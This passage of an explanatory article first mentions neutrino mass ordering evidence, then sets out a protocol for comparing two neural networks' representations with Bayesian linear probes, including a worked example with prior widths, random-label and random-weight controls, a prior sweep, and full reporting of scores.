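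That is still short of the five usually required for a discovery, and some of the evidence conflicts. Machado and Pinheiro (2026), in *Where does the neutrino Mass Ordering preference come from?*, found that reactor data favour the normal ordering when combined with data from the NOvA accelerator experiment, but the inverted ordering when combined with data from T2K, another accelerator experiment. A 3.5 percent shift in one experiment's measurement would reverse that part of the evidence. As of November 2026, the evidence clearly favours the normal ordering, and the main doubts concern measurements and the behaviour of dark energy more than priors.

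### A protocol for comparing two representations

An analyst comparing how simply two networks represent a property can combine these safeguards:

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Standardise the scale of the vectors | A network that wins because its vectors are larger | A method of standardising picked for its result |
| Fix and publish the prior before using the labels | A prior built around the fitted weights | A poor prior chosen in good faith, or one tuned on similar labels |
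| Run the probe on random labels | A probe that scores well by memorising | A probe that starts with weights that solve the real task |
| Run it on networks with random weights | Credit for what the input words already supply | A random copy made unusually weak |
| Sweep the prior's width and family | A result that holds only in a narrow range | Families outside the sweep, as with the neutrinos in 2017 |
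| Report every score | Selection of the best result | Runs that nobody recorded |

A small example shows the steps at work. Network A has vectors of 10 numbers and network B has vectors of 50. The analyst has 400 words and wants to predict a numerical property with a linear probe, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The analyst whitens the vectors, which gives every coordinate a standard deviation of 1. For a Gaussian prior of width $\tau$ on each of $d$ weights, the log evidence relative to a probe with all its weights at zero is

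$$E = \frac{nR}{2}\cdot\frac{n\tau^2}{1+n\tau^2} - \frac{d}{2}\ln(1+n\tau^2) ,$$

where $n$ is the number of words and $R$ is the sum of the squared best-fit weights. Suppose $R$ turns out to be 0.3 for A and 0.6 for B.

The analyst has to fix $\tau$ before knowing this. One rule, based on a prior predictive check, is to choose the width so that the probe's predictions have a standard deviation of 1 before training. This requires $\tau = 1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.316 for A and 0.141 for B. The scores are then 40.0 nats for A and 51.7 for B, so B wins by about 12. If the analyst had used A's width for both, A would have won by 16, although equal widths might look fairer. Publishing the rule in advance prevents anyone from switching rules after seeing the scores.

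On random labels, the scores average −14 for A and −33 for B, so neither probe gains anything by memorising. The null hypothesis here is simple, so the guarantee applies. The chance that noise alone would give B a score of 51.7 is below one in $10^{22}$, which shows that B's vectors carry information about the property. It doesn't show that B beats A, because both models in that comparison have unknown weights.

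Suppose that copies of A and B with random weights score 30 and 48. In that case, training added 10 nats to A's score and only about 4 to B's. B still encodes the property more simply under this prior, but most of its advantage existed before training.

For the sweep, the analyst varies the standard deviation of the untrained probe's predictions, keeping it equal for the two networks. B scores better between 0.33 and 1.7, by at most 14 nats, and A scores better outside that range. At 2, A is ahead by 5 nats, so a colleague who expected the property to vary twice as much as the noise would reach the opposite conclusion. The analyst should also try another family of priors, such as a neuron-pruning prior. The result under that prior will depend on how the whitening rotated the coordinates, so the analyst has to fix the rotation in advance too.

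The analyst should then report the scores of both networks, their random copies and the random labels at every width and for every family, along with any layers or probe designs tried and dropped. In this example, a reader would learn that B's lead of 12 nats holds over a fivefold range of prior scales and that A leads elsewhere. Reporting only the 12 nats would have left this out, even though the analyst fixed the prior in advance.
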